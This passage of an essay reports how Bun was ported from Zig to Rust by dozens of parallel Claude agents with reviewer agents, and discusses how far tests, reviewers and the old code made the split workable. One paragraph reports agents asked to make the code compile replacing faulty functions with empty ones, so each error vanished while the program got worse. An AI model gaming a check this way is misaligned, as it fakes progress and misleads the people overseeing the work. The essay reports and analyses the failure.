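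Sumner ran about 50 workflows, programs that start many copies of Claude and repeat a fixed series of steps. Up to 64 copies worked at once. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to which Rust patterns should replace which Zig patterns. Other agents then listed how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, information that Rust requires programmers to make explicit. After a trial with three files, he started the agents on all 1,448.

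For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the first agent's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code used another program to close a connection, then released the memory involved before that program had finished with it. That program would then have used the released memory and tried to release it again. The code looked fine and compiled without errors, but a reviewer spotted the problem. This is a useful kind of factored evaluation, since the reviewer found a serious mistake while seeing very little of the whole.

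Coordination failed almost as soon as the full translation began. The agents shared one copy of the files, and within about two minutes one had set aside all the unsaved changes, another had brought some back, and some changes had been thrown away. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and divided the agents among four separate copies.

A less obvious failure came later, when Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile and they started replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Each replacement removed an error, so every agent was making progress on its own task while the program as a whole got worse. Ought had worried about exactly this in 2018. Sumner changed the instructions and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

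As with Anthropic's research system, agents with a common goal interfered with each other, and one change to the instructions corrected all the agents. But Sumner noticed the problems partly because he knew the whole program. He had written the first version of Bun and spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows. A top worker with 15 minutes and no knowledge of Bun would have found the problems much harder to notice.

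Once the code compiled, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The number of test files that failed fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and eventually every file passed. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Sumner's figure of about $165,000 for the computation at Anthropic's normal prices. He adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since 17 June. According to a guide by Anthropic (2026), 19 things stopped working correctly after the switch, and the team has fixed them all.

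Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests can be relied on so heavily. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, points out that the same tests missed the many bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. He asks why they should now be enough to check a million lines that no person has reviewed. Rust partly resolves this objection, because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that the tests missed. But about 4% of the new code is in blocks where the compiler relaxes some of these checks, and a compiler can't detect that a program now does the wrong thing. The 19 faults show that some mistakes got past both the reviewers and the tests, and nobody knows how many remain.

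### What the old program provided

At a rough ten tokens per line, the Zig version of Bun is about five million tokens long, far more than any of the agents could read at once. The port is therefore good evidence that a group can finish a very large task when no member can take in all of it. It is much weaker evidence that people or models can split tasks in general, because the hardest part of the splitting was already done in the old program.

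Anthropic's guide explains that ports suit teams well because agents can translate thousands of files at the same time, using the old code to see what each file should do and the tests to check whether they have succeeded. Each failed test also becomes the next task, so nobody has to plan the later stages in detail. In Wentworth's terms, the old program supplied most of the interfaces. The difficulty between the lawyer and the business owner never came up, because half a million lines of code already recorded what the owner wanted.

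A faithful port also avoids most of the trouble that Byrnes describes, since the agents aren't supposed to solve a problem in one place by redesigning something elsewhere. One important exception arose because Sumner wanted to divide the new program into about 100 packages. Rust doesn't allow packages to depend on each other in a circle, as parts of the old code did, so agents had to decide which code to move from one package to another. One workflow worked out where everything should go and wrote it down, and a second made the changes. This is some evidence that a team can handle connections between distant parts, at least when a compiler can point out every circle that remains.

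In a second port described in Anthropic's guide, Mike Krieger, who also works at Anthropic, turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no tests that would work on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on the old and new programs and compared the results. Krieger ran the entire port three times, discarding the first two results and improving the rules between runs. His case suggests that a team can sometimes build its own tests. But he had a working program that gave the right answers, and the thirty readers of Clara's novel have nothing like that to compare their answer with.

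Anthropic says its developers ported ten code packages in a month and describes two of the ports in detail. It doesn't say how many attempts failed, or how many projects nobody tried because they looked too hard to divide. It also sells the models that did the work and is the source for the costs and most of the other figures. Outsiders can run the new Bun, but they can't repeat the internal test on which the research team scored 90.2% higher.

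Nobody has reported a similar result for designing a program like Bun with no old version to copy, where a problem in one part may be a reason to change another. Sumner did that job by himself, and it took him a year.
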